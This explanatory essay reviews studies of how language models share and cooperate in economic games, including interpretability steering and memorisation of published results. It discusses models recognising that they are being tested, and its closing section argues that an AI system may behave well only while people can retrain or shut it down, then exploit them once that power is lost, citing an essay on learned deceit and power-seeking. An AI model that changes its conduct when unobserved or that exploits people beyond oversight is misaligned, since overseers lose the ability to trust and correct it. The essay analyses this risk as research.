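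GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99 of its 100 games. o1 gave nothing in 16 games, and its average and spread are what would result if it had given half in the other 84. So o1 mostly split evenly like GPT-4o and sometimes kept everything as a selfish player would, rather than being slightly less generous in every game.

The other three reasoning models gave an average of 28% to 32%, close to the human average of 28%. DeepSeek-R1's gifts had a standard deviation of only 4 points, whereas many people give nothing and many others give half. R1 could produce such gifts if it had learned the published average, but its gifts would vary much more if it were imitating individual people. R1 also gave almost nothing when Polachek and colleagues advised it in the prompt to give the minimum, so neither amount is a good measure of how much it cares about the recipient.

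### Less giving or less trust

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning pushes models toward individual rationality. The much larger drops in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma seem to support this, but a player can stop cooperating without caring any less about the partner.

Take a player whose weights on being ahead and being behind are both 0.6 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. She splits evenly as dictator. In this prisoner's dilemma, she values mutual giving at 200 and mutual keeping at 100. If she keeps her points while her partner gives, she ends up with 300 to the partner's nothing, which she values at 120. If she gives while the partner keeps, she values the result at −180. When the partner gives with probability *q*, she therefore prefers to give only if

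200*q* − 180(1 − *q*) > 120*q* + 100(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be above 78%. If more thought lowers her estimate from 90% to 70%, she switches from giving to keeping, though her preferences are the same as before. This could account for much of the difference between o1's 79-point fall in the prisoner's dilemma and its 8-point fall in the dictator game, where the partner has no decision to predict.

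DeepSeek-V3 had already reached this position without special training in reasoning. It gave away almost half of its points as dictator but cooperated in only 3% of the prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperating would have given the partner twice what the model gave up. Generosity alone can't explain both results, but an expectation that the partner would defect might.

The comparison between companies' ordinary and reasoning models has another weakness. Li and Shirado have to assume that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o1, released that December, share their training data and methods. They don't need this assumption for the Claude pair, where extended thinking lowered dictator gifts by 9 points but hardly affected cooperation in the other two games.

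Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason before playing the public goods game. Its cooperation rate was 96% when it answered in one step and 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps. Most of the drop had occurred by five or six steps. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7%. These tests keep the model fixed and still find a large effect, unlike the test on Claude.

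The instructions may have contributed to the drop in cooperation. GPT-4o composed its own list of steps, and in the example that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to allow for uncertainty and protect its own interest, which the game's rules didn't require. Asking for steps can make an open question look like a problem with a correct solution, and the textbook solution of this game is to keep the points. Telling a model to reconsider also hints that its first answer was wrong. A useful control would be to give the same instruction to a model that had first chosen to keep its points and see how often it switched to contributing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, so more reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation.

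### When the model can punish

In the other three games, the model was the player who could retaliate. In an ultimatum game, it named the smallest offer it would accept. In a simultaneous exchange, the model gave 50 points and its partner gave nothing, and the model could then give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In the last game, it could do the same to a stranger who had taken points from a third player. A player who wants only points and expects no further dealings would accept any offer and never give up points to punish.

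| Pair | Smallest acceptable offer | Punished its own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0% → 6.8% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9.2% → 7.6% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% → 21.9% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |

The OpenAI and Google results mostly fit a move toward selfish play, although the difference between the offers GPT-4o and o1 would accept could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's results don't fit, because it gave less than DeepSeek-V3 as dictator but demanded more than twice as much when it was the responder. A player who considered about a quarter a decent share would give and demand roughly what R1 did. Claude with extended thinking likewise had mixed results, punishing less on its own behalf but more in the other two games.

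GPT-4o's answers are hard to reconcile with any single preference. It gave half as dictator but would accept a tenth as responder. Gemma-7B showed the same mismatch, which Fehr and Schmidt's theory rules out. GPT-4o also rarely punished a partner who had exploited it but nearly always punished someone who had exploited a third player, although punishing cost the same in both cases. Anger at being cheated should produce the opposite pattern. Training a model to put other people's interests before its own might explain the result, but nobody has tested this.

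Li and Shirado then had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four, in every possible mix. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures appear to be the group's gain over keeping its points, because each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, and 40 contributions (four players over ten rounds) would add 4,000. If so, the groups achieved 98% and 19% of the possible gain.

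In mixed groups, GPT-4o's cooperation fell over the rounds and o1's rose. Cooperation in groups with two of each model started at about 58% and ended below 50%. GPT-4o's near-perfect cooperation was therefore conditional, even though it looked like a fixed default in the single-round game. o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but would have earned still more in a group that cooperated. The prompts never announced a last round, so these games can't show which model would have stopped cooperating once nobody could respond.

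To explain their results, Li and Shirado suggest that models learn to give from training on human feedback, and that reasoning techniques lead them to act competitively because those techniques originated in poker programs. The poker explanation is speculative, and their experiments don't test it.

### Reasons that come after the answer

A model's stated reasons for sharing may not reveal its motive, because it produces them the same way it produces its answer, by predicting which text comes next. If it names a number first and explains it afterwards, the explanation only has to fit that number. "Because it's fair" is a likely continuation after an offer of 50, whatever produced the offer. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* and conclude that such explanations are narratives, not the underlying process. They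 infer this from how models generate text and didn't test it directly.

Reasoning written before the answer is better evidence of motive than reasoning written after it, because the steps are part of the model's input when it produces the number. Li and Shirado's results with GPT-4o show that requiring written steps changes the choice, but not that the reasons in those steps caused the change. The model may already favor an answer before it writes anything, then produce an argument that leads there, and the argument may omit whatever made the model favor that answer.

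Other people's reasoning can also change a model's decision. Fan and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B respond to ultimatum offers after reading six sample decisions and the reasons for them. By varying how many of those decisions were acceptances, they moved the offer at which the model began to accept from roughly 10 tokens to 40. The reasons the model wrote would then partly reflect the samples.

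Editing the model's written reasoning provides a stricter test. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote that a refusal would cost it 19 rupees and then offered 5. A researcher could delete that sentence, let the model continue from the edited text, and repeat this many times. If the offers fell toward one rupee, the sentence about refusal had helped raise them. If they stayed at 5, either something else motivated the offer or the model still took the risk of refusal into account without writing it down.

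### Finding the features that change a gift

Reading a model's internal numbers avoids the problem of self-description. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave away 46.4% as dictator under their neutral prompt, 49.1% with the generous persona and 22.1% with the selfish one. They ran each prompt once and calculated these percentages by averaging the most likely numerical answers, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them.

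The model processes text in 32 layers. After each layer, it holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every word or piece of a word, and each number takes part in representing many concepts at once. To untangle them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a much larger dictionary:

internal state ≈ sum of (strength of feature) × (direction of feature) + a constant.

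Each dictionary entry, or feature, is a direction in the space of 4,096 numbers. In any one state, nearly all features have a strength of zero. The dictionary here has about 262,000 features per layer, 64 times the length of the list. Features often correspond to something a person can recognize. For example, one makes the model more likely to output "split" and "50", and another makes it more likely to output "zero".

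Zhang and colleagues subtracted the internal state under the selfish prompt from the state under the generous one and looked for the features that made up the difference. They kept a feature only if it pointed in the same direction in eight reworded pairs of prompts, which used sums of $20, $70 or $128 and words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". The 2,048 strongest features, about one in 4,000 of the total, were the candidates.

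These features might only accompany the change in giving, so the researchers used activation patching to test whether they cause it. They ran the generous prompt but replaced the chosen features' values with those recorded under the selfish prompt, leaving everything else unchanged. With all 2,048 features patched, the gift fell from 49.1% to 30.5%, more than two thirds of the way to the amount given under the selfish prompt.

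They also sorted the features by the kind of question that activates them. One group, which they call deliberative, was more active on arithmetic and logic puzzles, and the other on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. Patching the deliberative group lowered the gift by 10.3 points. Patching the quick group lowered it by 1.0, not much more than the half-point effect of patching a random set of unclassified features.

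These results don't establish that the model's generosity is a deliberate calculation. The deliberative features are those that respond to puzzles, many of which have numerical answers. Since a gift is also a number, these features may sit close to the step where the model settles on an amount. Patching features linked to words such as "half", "equal" and "zero" changed the gift substantially, while patching features linked to emotional words did almost nothing, which also suggests that the intervention acts more on the answer than on a feeling behind it. The quick and deliberative features also interact. Patching both lowered the gift by 18.8 points, far more than the 11.3-point sum of their separate effects, so the quick features matter a good deal once the deliberative ones have changed.

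Zhang and colleagues suggest that fairness in this model may depend on deliberative processing rather than an automatic response. They use "deliberative" differently from Li and Shirado, so the two studies' conclusions may not conflict. A feature that is active on arithmetic questions can operate in a single step, before the model has written any reasoning.

### Whether steering changes the offer gap

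Patching swaps recorded values, while steering adds an adjustable multiple of a direction to the model's internal state. Zhang and colleagues combined the generous-minus-selfish differences in 655 features into one direction and steered with it under a neutral prompt. A positive multiple concentrated the dictator's answers on an even split, and a negative one moved them toward zero.

The same direction, derived from the dictator game alone, also changed the model's choices in games where the other player can respond. Positive steering raised its ultimatum offers, the smallest offer it would accept and its contributions to a public good, and negative steering lowered them. In the trust game, an investor sends money, which is tripled before it reaches the receiver, who may return some of it. The model normally sent 16.4% of its money, but 43.2% with positive steering and 2.8% with negative.

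Even if a model's sharing has a common source across these games, its ultimatum offers may still be partly strategic. People's offers probably combine concern for the other player with fear of refusal, and changing either one would change the offer.

The offer gap can help show what steering has changed. Suppose the direction controls *b*, the weight on being ahead, in a player who also forecasts refusals. The table uses the squared version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the acceptance chances given earlier for the selfish proposer, and five possible offers from 10% to 50%.

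| Weight on being ahead (*b*) | Dictator gift | Best ultimatum offer | Offer gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 40 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 40% | 32 |
| 0.6 | 29% | 40% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 36% | 40% | 4 |

As a model's concern for the recipient rises, its dictator-game gift grows and closes the gap with its ultimatum-game offer, which stays the same because the risk of refusal had already set it. An internal direction that only raised or lowered answers would move gifts and offers together, leaving the gap about the same. If the direction controlled the model's forecast of refusals, it would change offers but not gifts.

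Zhang and colleagues plot the steered ultimatum offers as curves without giving averages, so readers can't calculate how the gap changed. Negative steering did lower ultimatum offers, but a player who had merely stopped caring about the responder would still offer 40% in the table. The steering direction therefore probably affects more than concern for the responder, unless the model expects responders to accept very little. Any follow-up should concentrate on negative steering, because a model that already gives 46.4% can rise only slightly before reaching an even split.

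Steering toward generosity raised the smallest offer the model would accept. This is another reason to doubt that the direction represents altruism, as Zhang and colleagues' name for it implies. A responder who cares about the proposer's money should accept less, since a refusal leaves both with nothing. Either a stronger preference for equal shares or a general tendency to answer "50" would have this effect.

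The pull toward "50" is a serious alternative explanation. Without steering, the model gave away 46 dollars when each was worth one dollar to the other player, but as an investor it sent only 16 when each was worth three and some might come back. A player willing to give 46 in the first game has little reason to send less in the second. Positive steering brought the amount sent close to half in that game too. According to Zhang and colleagues, the direction also affected how the model divided money between a safe and a risky asset and between today and next year, although neither task involves another player. They see a parallel with people, whose attitudes to risk, time and others are correlated. To rule out a general effect on numbers, they steered the model on three arithmetic puzzles, and the answers hardly changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, which steering may not easily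 change. Asking the model to divide 100 marbles between two boxes would be a stricter test.

Their experiment also includes two extra dictator games. Each dollar given up is worth four dollars to the recipient in one game and 25 cents in the other, so equal payoffs require gifts of 20 and 80 dollars respectively. Under positive steering, a preference for equality should move the gifts toward those amounts, while a tendency to give half should bring both to 50. The average gifts in these games would be better evidence of motive than the shift in the curves.

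Even a clear result wouldn't show where the direction came from. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model learned these features from regularities in its training text, and a habit copied from text could be found in the network just as a preference could.

### Other attempts to change giving from inside

Fan and colleagues steered a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, as it played the responder. They used a simpler tool, a linear probe, which finds the direction that best separates two sets of internal states. They labeled the states in which the model had accepted an offer as high in altruism and those in which it had refused as low. Altruism here means accepting a poor offer, so steering toward it lowers the smallest offer the model will accept, while steering toward generosity in Zhang and colleagues' experiment raises it.

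By adding different amounts of this direction, they could set the acceptance threshold anywhere from about 30 to 60 tokens. A threshold of 60 means refusing an even split, which no inequity-averse or selfish player would do. The probe may not have found altruism, because the accepted offers were mostly the large ones, and a direction that represents only how large an offer looks would separate the two sets equally well.

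*What Do LLMs Want?* (Palmer et al., 2025) reports that most models favor equal splits in dictator-style games, and estimates that their aversion to inequality is above the usual human level. Steering and prompts that hid the social context both led the models to keep more, while personas had less effect. In the small model that Zhang and colleagues tested, however, one persona word cut the gift by more than half.

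*Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) comes closest to studying the threat of retaliation through a model's internals. Ma had Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator and varied the character's age and sex, whether the game allowed taking as well as giving, and whether the two players would meet afterwards. Only 571 of 1,000 replies got the final payoffs right. In those, the model gave half 65% of the time and nothing otherwise. The odds of giving were 2.26 times as high if the players would meet, which would raise the share of givers from, say, 55% to 73%. The extra giving could be strategic, since a recipient who meets the dictator later has some chance to retaliate, but the model may also treat an acquaintance better than a stranger.

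Ma calculated how each factor shifted the model's internal state and how far that shift pointed toward giving half instead of nothing. The shift for a future meeting pointed toward giving only weakly in the early layers and more strongly in the later ones. He then injected the shift for a female character at each of 31 layers and 61 strengths. It had a statistically significant effect on giving in 320 of the 1,891 combinations, and 315 of those effects were positive, even though many of the injections pushed away from "female". The strength of the injection was almost unrelated to the size of the effect.

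Ma attributes this to complex interactions inside the model, but the injections may have had very little effect. Female characters already gave slightly more often before any injection, though the difference was too small to be significant in a single run. If that difference is real, repeating the experiment with no injection would give a significant positive result by chance about 20% of the time, close to Ma's rate of 17%.

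His method would be more useful for studying the veto. A researcher could take the difference between a model's internal states with and without the sentence that lets the responder refuse, then remove that difference while the model plays the ultimatum game. If the veto raises offers through this part of the internal state, offers should drop to the level of dictator gifts. The same edit shouldn't change dictator gifts, because the dictator prompt contains no veto.

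## Memory of published experiments, wording and missing stakes

A model's motive may not be clear even if it offers more when the responder can reject the offer. It may have recalled how people play the ultimatum game, reacted to an incidental phrase in the prompt, or shared freely because it has no use for money.

### Recognizing the game and recalling the results

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning shows that a model can recognize the ultimatum game without being told its name. Polachek and colleagues called their experiment a "study of decision-making" and explained the rules, but never used the word "ultimatum". The model still referred to "this ultimatum game" in its first lines and wrote that it remembered "from studies" that people don't always act rationally.

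Researchers often reuse the instructions from human experiments, which makes the experiments easy for models to recognize. Lu, Aleta and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research*, reprint the dictator prompt that Brookins and DeBacker gave GPT-3.5. In the prompt, the players are called "allocator" and "recipient", their roles are assigned at random, and they are told they will not knowingly meet. Newer models may also have trained on this prompt and on accounts of how GPT-3.5 answered it.

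A model can recognize the dictator game without remembering how people play it. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 dictator experiments in 12 countries and asked it how 1,000 people would choose. In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. The table covers the 41 standard games for which the researchers had the full distribution of gifts.

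| Gift | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

The same overestimate appeared in experiments that were online before 2021, the year GPT-4's training data ended. That data probably included descriptions of many of these experiments, but GPT-4's estimates were still off by about 12 points.

A model that copies people may therefore copy a mistaken impression of them. It could then give 42% in the dictator game instead of the published 28%, and a 42% gift is easy to confuse with a weak preference for equality. However, GPT-4's own gifts don't fit this account well. They stayed near half in Polachek's experiment, where the prompt asked for a human answer, but GPT-4 should have given less if it was acting out its forecast of people. Researchers could check this for any model by asking for its own decision and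 its forecast of people's decisions in separate prompts with identical rules, then comparing the two distributions.

Another check is to run the games on a model before and after its training as an assistant. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a large-scale study which found that this training makes models worse at mimicking people, and that the effect grows with each generation. If even splits appeared only after the training, they would come from the training rather than from memory of human play. Before this training, the model wouldn't reliably follow instructions, so the researcher would have to write the game as a story that breaks off just before the dictator names an amount.

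### Games that no model could have read about

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, tried to keep models from relying on recall by disguising familiar games and adding new ones. They had noticed that words such as "opponent" and "cooperate" led models to reproduce memorized scenarios instead of reasoning about the payoffs, so they wrote "other player" and randomly assigned the labels A and B to the two choices.

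The human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona. In each game, two players each chose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each earned 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned *S* and the defector earned *T*. Whole-number values of *S* from 0 to 10 and *T* from 5 to 15 give 121 games. Some are prisoner's dilemmas, and in others cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does. Each of three small open models played every game 20 times.

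| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Llama's choices were closer to people's than the Nash equilibrium was, while Qwen played close to the equilibrium. But when Llama had to answer with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern emerged only after the researchers had it reason in steps and used Qwen to discard replies with logical or arithmetical errors. They developed this procedure on the same games they used to compare Llama with people, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

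They then widened the range of *S* and *T* to 0 to 20, which added 320 games that nobody had run on people. Llama kept cooperating when *S* was at least as large as *T*, meaning a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as the defector. About 30% of the people in Barcelona had followed the same rule.

The new games can distinguish this rule from the equilibrium. Suppose *S* and *T* are both 20, and the other player cooperates with probability *p*. Cooperating earns 10*p* + 20(1 − *p*) on average, and defecting earns 20*p* + 5(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.6, so in equilibrium each player cooperates 60% of the time, while a player following Llama's rule always cooperates. Cera Palatsi and colleagues preregistered the experiment that would settle such cases, publishing its design and their predictions in advance, but their paper reports no human play in the new games.

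The researchers argue that the models can't just have memorized the original results, because nobody had played the new games and because three models with similar training text behaved so differently. Neither argument is decisive. A model can extend a remembered rule to new numbers, and without human data nobody knows whether Llama's extension is right. Models trained on similar text can also remember different things. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have seen more game theory in training. If so, its equilibrium play would also be a kind of recall.

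The study also provides little evidence about fairness under threat. In every game the players moved only once and at the same time, so neither could retaliate. The rule that Llama shared with many people was to avoid falling behind, which is closer to envy than to generosity.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, collected human results for new games. They illustrate the problem of memory with a dictator game in which the dictator has 20 dollars to divide. A model told to give a random amount between 6 and 9 dollars might match the human gifts perfectly, but the instruction makes no sense when the sum is 5 dollars. A model told that it is self-interested but fair might also match them, and it can adapt to the new sum.

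Manning and Horton used a game in which each player asks for 11 to 20 shekels, receives that amount and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Without added instructions, GPT-4o almost always asked for 19, the best reply to someone who asks for 20. Manning and Horton wrote prompts describing players who think different numbers of steps ahead, and mixed them to match fewer than 200 human choices. They also built agents that always picked a fixed number. The fixed-number agents fitted the original data perfectly and the steps-ahead agents fitted them well, but only the steps-ahead agents also predicted people's choices in altered versions of the game. In four new games with 955 participants, their prediction error was at least 53% lower than that of GPT-4o without the added instructions.

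For a larger test, they generated 883,320 games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. The prompted agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did on its own, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did. GPT-4o on its own therefore gave those choices about 10% less probability than the equilibrium did (1.38/1.54 ≈ 0.90).

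Human-like offers in famous games are weak evidence of a motive, because the resemblance may disappear when the game is unfamiliar. The success of the prompted agents isn't evidence of a motive either, since Manning and Horton told them how to think and measured only how well they predicted people.

### System prompts, units and verbs

Developers usually put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to measure how such instructions and other details change the amount given in the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request to divide a sum with another participant and sent each one ten times.

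They varied one element at a time, using eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units. One system prompt was empty, three were short, and four were long prompts from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chat products. The units included several currencies, liters of water and kilograms of rice. The defaults were the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and a sum of 10 dollars.

For most models, the typical answer was an even split under every system prompt, amount and unit. This included the empty prompt, so the instruction to be helpful can't be the source of the even split. The short prompts made little difference except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's prompt had no significant effect.

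When models didn't split the money evenly, they usually gave away more than half. Grok, Gemini and Llama often did this, while Qwen was more likely to keep the larger part. Gemini also gave away a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. It was far more generous when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin".

The paper is inconsistent about which models were stable. It lists Llama among the models that hardly changed with the system prompt, but also among those that became much more generous under two of the prompts. It says DeepSeek almost always split evenly in every setting, but also reports that DeepSeek's own prompt made it more generous.

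The way answers were converted into data could also have produced some of the odd results. Each model answered in prose, then converted its own answer into the amounts kept and given. If it swapped the two amounts, the data would show a generous gift when the original answer was to keep most of the money. Using one independent reader to convert all eight models' answers, with people checking a sample, would rule this out.

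Sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself show that a player has no motive, because people are sensitive to wording too. Capraro and colleagues include six experiments in which dictators could only keep everything or give everything, and which differed only in the verb for the available action. The altruistic option was chosen by 5% of people when the verb was "boost" and 29% when it was "steal". The payoffs were the same, but stealing breaks a norm and failing to boost someone does not. GPT-4 correctly predicted more altruism under "steal", but it overestimated both figures, predicting 37% for "boost" and 55% for "steal".

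"BTC" and "Bitcoin" mean the same thing, so neither concern for the recipient nor a norm about sharing could justify a different gift. Gemini's answer must have depended on something else. Researchers can use such pairs to estimate how much of a model's variation is unrelated to the decision. If swapping synonyms changes a gift by 20 points, a 15-point gap between offers from a single pair of prompts is weak evidence.

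Assigning a model a persona also changes how much it gives, but personas don't always rank in the intended order. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) gave GPT models cooperative, altruistic, competitive and selfish characters. In the dictator game, the models broadly followed these descriptions, but altruistic characters did not give significantly more than cooperative ones. Lu and colleagues report that in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, selfish characters cooperated somewhat more than competitive ones, and that results changed between updates of the same model.

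The required form of the answer matters for similar reasons. Polachek and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues asked for only a number, and Brookins and DeBacker told GPT-3.5 not to give its reasoning. Llama chose almost at random when it had to name a single letter, which suggests that such answers can be poor evidence even of what a model would choose after working through the payoffs. Letting a model reason may change its choice as well as clarify it, as Li and Shirado found with GPT-4o, so a study should report answers given both with and without reasoning.

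### When the offer gap cancels out wording

The offer gap is the ultimatum offer minus the dictator gift. If a change of wording raises the offer by *u* points and the gift by *d* points, the gap changes by *u* − *d*, so the effects of wording cancel out only if it shifts both amounts equally.

Gifts and offers are likely to shift by different amounts, because many models rarely offer more than half, which limits how far an already high offer can rise. If a model gives 30% and offers 45%, a system prompt that pushes every answer up to 15 points toward half would raise the gift to 45% but the offer only to 50%. The gap would fall from 15 points to 5, even though the prompt hadn't changed how the model accounts for the veto.

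A prompt that makes the model give more weight to the other player's payoff would also narrow the gap. As in the earlier steering example, the dictator gift would rise, while the risk of refusal would keep the best ultimatum offer the same. Any measured gap therefore depends on the system prompt as well as the model.

The existing experiments can't show how large these effects are, because each made its change in only one game. Einwiller and colleagues varied the wording in the dictator game, which measures only *d*. Polachek and colleagues repeated the request to answer as a human in the ultimatum game, which measures only *u*. To measure the effects, a researcher would have to make each change in both games and report how much the gap varies.

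Matching two prompts is also difficult. Polachek and colleagues meant to call the dictator's partner the "receiver", but one sentence of the dictator prompt still refers to the "responder". Because that is the term used in the ultimatum game, it could lead a model to answer as if the other player can refuse the offer.

### Sharing money that has no use

People in these experiments usually take their earnings home, whereas a model's rupees or dollars exist only in the prompt. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can show why this matters. Suppose each unit of money is worth *v* to the player instead of 1. A dictator who gives a share *s* of up to one half then has a satisfaction of

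*U* = *v*(1 − *s*) − *b*(1 − 2*s*).

If she gives one more unit, she loses *v* and reduces the penalty for being ahead by 2*b*, so she splits evenly whenever *b* is above *v*/2. When money has its full value (*v* = 1), this threshold is one half, as before. When money has a tenth of that value, the threshold falls to 0.05. A model with only a slight aversion to inequality would then give half as dictator and offer half as proposer, and its choices would look like those of someone with a strong sense of fairness.

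A model's choices reveal only the ratio of *b*, its dislike of inequality, to *v*, the value it places on money. Palmer and colleagues estimated that most models dislike inequality more than people usually do, but the standard formula behind such estimates sets *v* to 1, so indifference to imaginary money would produce the same result.

Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, tried to give OpenAI's models something of real value. They used tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, because OpenAI sells its services in them. Each model first chose its own payoff from a range, and the choice affected nobody else. It then played dictator games in which the recipient was another AI agent, the human experimenter or an anonymous charity.

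The solitary choice is a valuable check. If a model doesn't take the largest payoff when it has no reason to leave anything behind, it isn't trying to earn more, so its later gifts aren't sacrifices. But passing the check shows at most that *v* is above zero, because a player who cares very slightly about tokens would also take the largest amount, as would a model with a habit of picking the biggest number.

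The choice of recipients also helps. Some of the models Araujo and Uhlig tested made larger ultimatum offers to people than to other AIs, and interpreting that difference requires the dictator-game comparison that this choice provides.

It is less clear that the models had anything to lose. The tokens were worth money to whoever was paying for the service, but a model that gave them away had already finished its answer and had no further use for them. The work appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 under a new title, *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models*. "Simulate" is the better word, because the models may have given up nothing they could use.

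When nothing is at stake, a model's choice is also hard to distinguish from a claim about itself. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) tests whether models' descriptions of their own altruism predict their altruistic choices. If those choices are hypothetical, a match between the descriptions and the choices may show only that a model describes itself consistently.

A more convincing stake would be a resource that the model needs for a task in the same session. For example, a researcher could give an AI agent 100 database searches and 20 research questions to answer, then let it transfer some of the searches to another agent with the same workload. The researcher would first measure how many questions the agent answers with 100, 75 and 50 searches, to learn how much giving searches away reduces its performance. In the ultimatum version, the other agent could refuse the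 division and leave both with no searches. The agent would need the searches only because of an assigned task, but giving them away would at least reduce the number of questions it could answer.

### Recognizing an experiment

A participant who knows she is in an experiment may give what she thinks the experimenter wants to see. *The effect of conversation on altruism* mentions this and self-signaling (giving to feel like a generous person) as reasons why dictator gifts are an imperfect measure of altruism. A model has even more reason to suspect an experiment, because researchers often announce one in the prompt.

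DeepSeek-R1's remark that Polachek's experiment might be testing obedience to the advice shows that a model can consider what an experiment is testing. Cera Palatsi and colleagues' observation about game-theory vocabulary comes closest to showing that recognition changes how a model plays, but they made it while refining their prompts and don't report cooperation rates with and without that vocabulary.

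Recognizing the game could bias a model's results in either direction. The model might give half because that looks kind, or offer one rupee because it treats the game as an exam and that is the textbook solution. The offer gap doesn't correct for this bias if the model treats the dictator game as a test of kindness and the ultimatum game as a test of reasoning. Its dictator gifts would then exceed its ultimatum offers, as they did for five of Polachek's ten models.

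A researcher could measure the effect by presenting the same division both as an economics experiment and as ordinary work, such as dividing a shared budget between two teams. Asking the model whether it suspects a test could make it suspect one, so the researcher should instead ask fresh copies that read the prompt but don't play. Their answers would show how recognizable each version is as a test, but not whether the copies that played had considered that they might be in one.

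### Designing a better test

A convincing test would use many situations instead of one famous game. Manning and Horton's method of drawing games at random from a large family would work well. The family could vary the sum, the setting, the names of the players, the system prompt and the fraction the proposer keeps after a refusal.

Each situation would need two versions that differ as little as possible. Deleting the rule about refusals shortens the prompt and removes the idea of refusing, so it would be better to keep the rule in both versions and make refusal harmless to the proposer in one, as in the impunity game. The players' titles, the advice and the length of the prompt would then stay the same.

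Experiments should also vary the exchange rate between the players' payoffs. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, applied this idea to ChatGPT-3.5 by multiplying the dictator's donations, to separate the pull of an obvious number from inequality aversion and altruism. The version with a veto should use the same multiplication.

The researcher would use separate prompts to ask the model to calculate both players' payoffs after a refusal, choose a payoff for itself alone, and estimate how often people would accept each offer. The researcher should publish each explanation's predictions before collecting any replies, because nearly any pattern of offers can seem strategic afterwards.

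The number of situations matters far more than the number of repetitions. In Manning and Horton's analysis, extra replies to the same prompt reduce only the noise within that prompt. Suppose the true gap has a standard deviation of 15 points across situations, and pairs of replies within a situation have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 300 pairs from a single situation, the standard error of the estimated average gap is about 15 points. Spreading the same 300 pairs evenly over 30 situations reduces it to about 3 points.

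## What the tests can say about AI systems that people cannot punish

In all of these experiments, the developer who reads the results could still punish the model by retraining it or shutting it down. Some writers on AI risk worry about future systems so capable that nobody could do either. Games in which the other player cannot retaliate are a small-scale version of that situation.

### The argument from lost power to retaliate

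The argument that connects the games to AI risk runs as follows.

1. People treat one another decently partly because those they wrong can retaliate.
2. A model trained on human writing may learn the decent behavior itself, or it may learn the reasoning that makes decency pay.
3. While people can still correct the system or shut it down, both lead to the same conduct.
4. Once people have lost that power, a system that learned only the reasoning has no motive to go on treating them well.
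5. Good conduct now therefore doesn't settle what the system will do then.

Suppose a system could gain *G* by exploiting people, would lose *L* if they retaliated, and expects retaliation with probability *p*. Let *m* be its own aversion to exploiting them, in the same units. It exploits them when

*G* > *pL* + *m*.

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 100, a system with no aversion behaves well whenever *p* is above 10%, so we can't infer *m* from its good behavior at *p* = 50%. In a dictator game *p* is zero, at least inside the game, so an even split shows that *m* is at least as large as the gain from keeping the rest. But that gain is imaginary money, which may be worth almost nothing to a model. A system that could take control of a company or a country would face a far larger *G*, and nobody knows whether *m* would grow with it.

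A forum essay, *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, comes closest to making the whole argument. It claims that people cooperate as allies, and that an alliance lasts only while each side benefits. Employers and employees, for example, act as if they cared about each other's interests until the employee resigns or the employer announces layoffs. The essay argues that a model trained on human writing picks up this outlook, along with deceit and power-seeking. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would gain nothing from the alliance because it could do anything people offered to do better itself.

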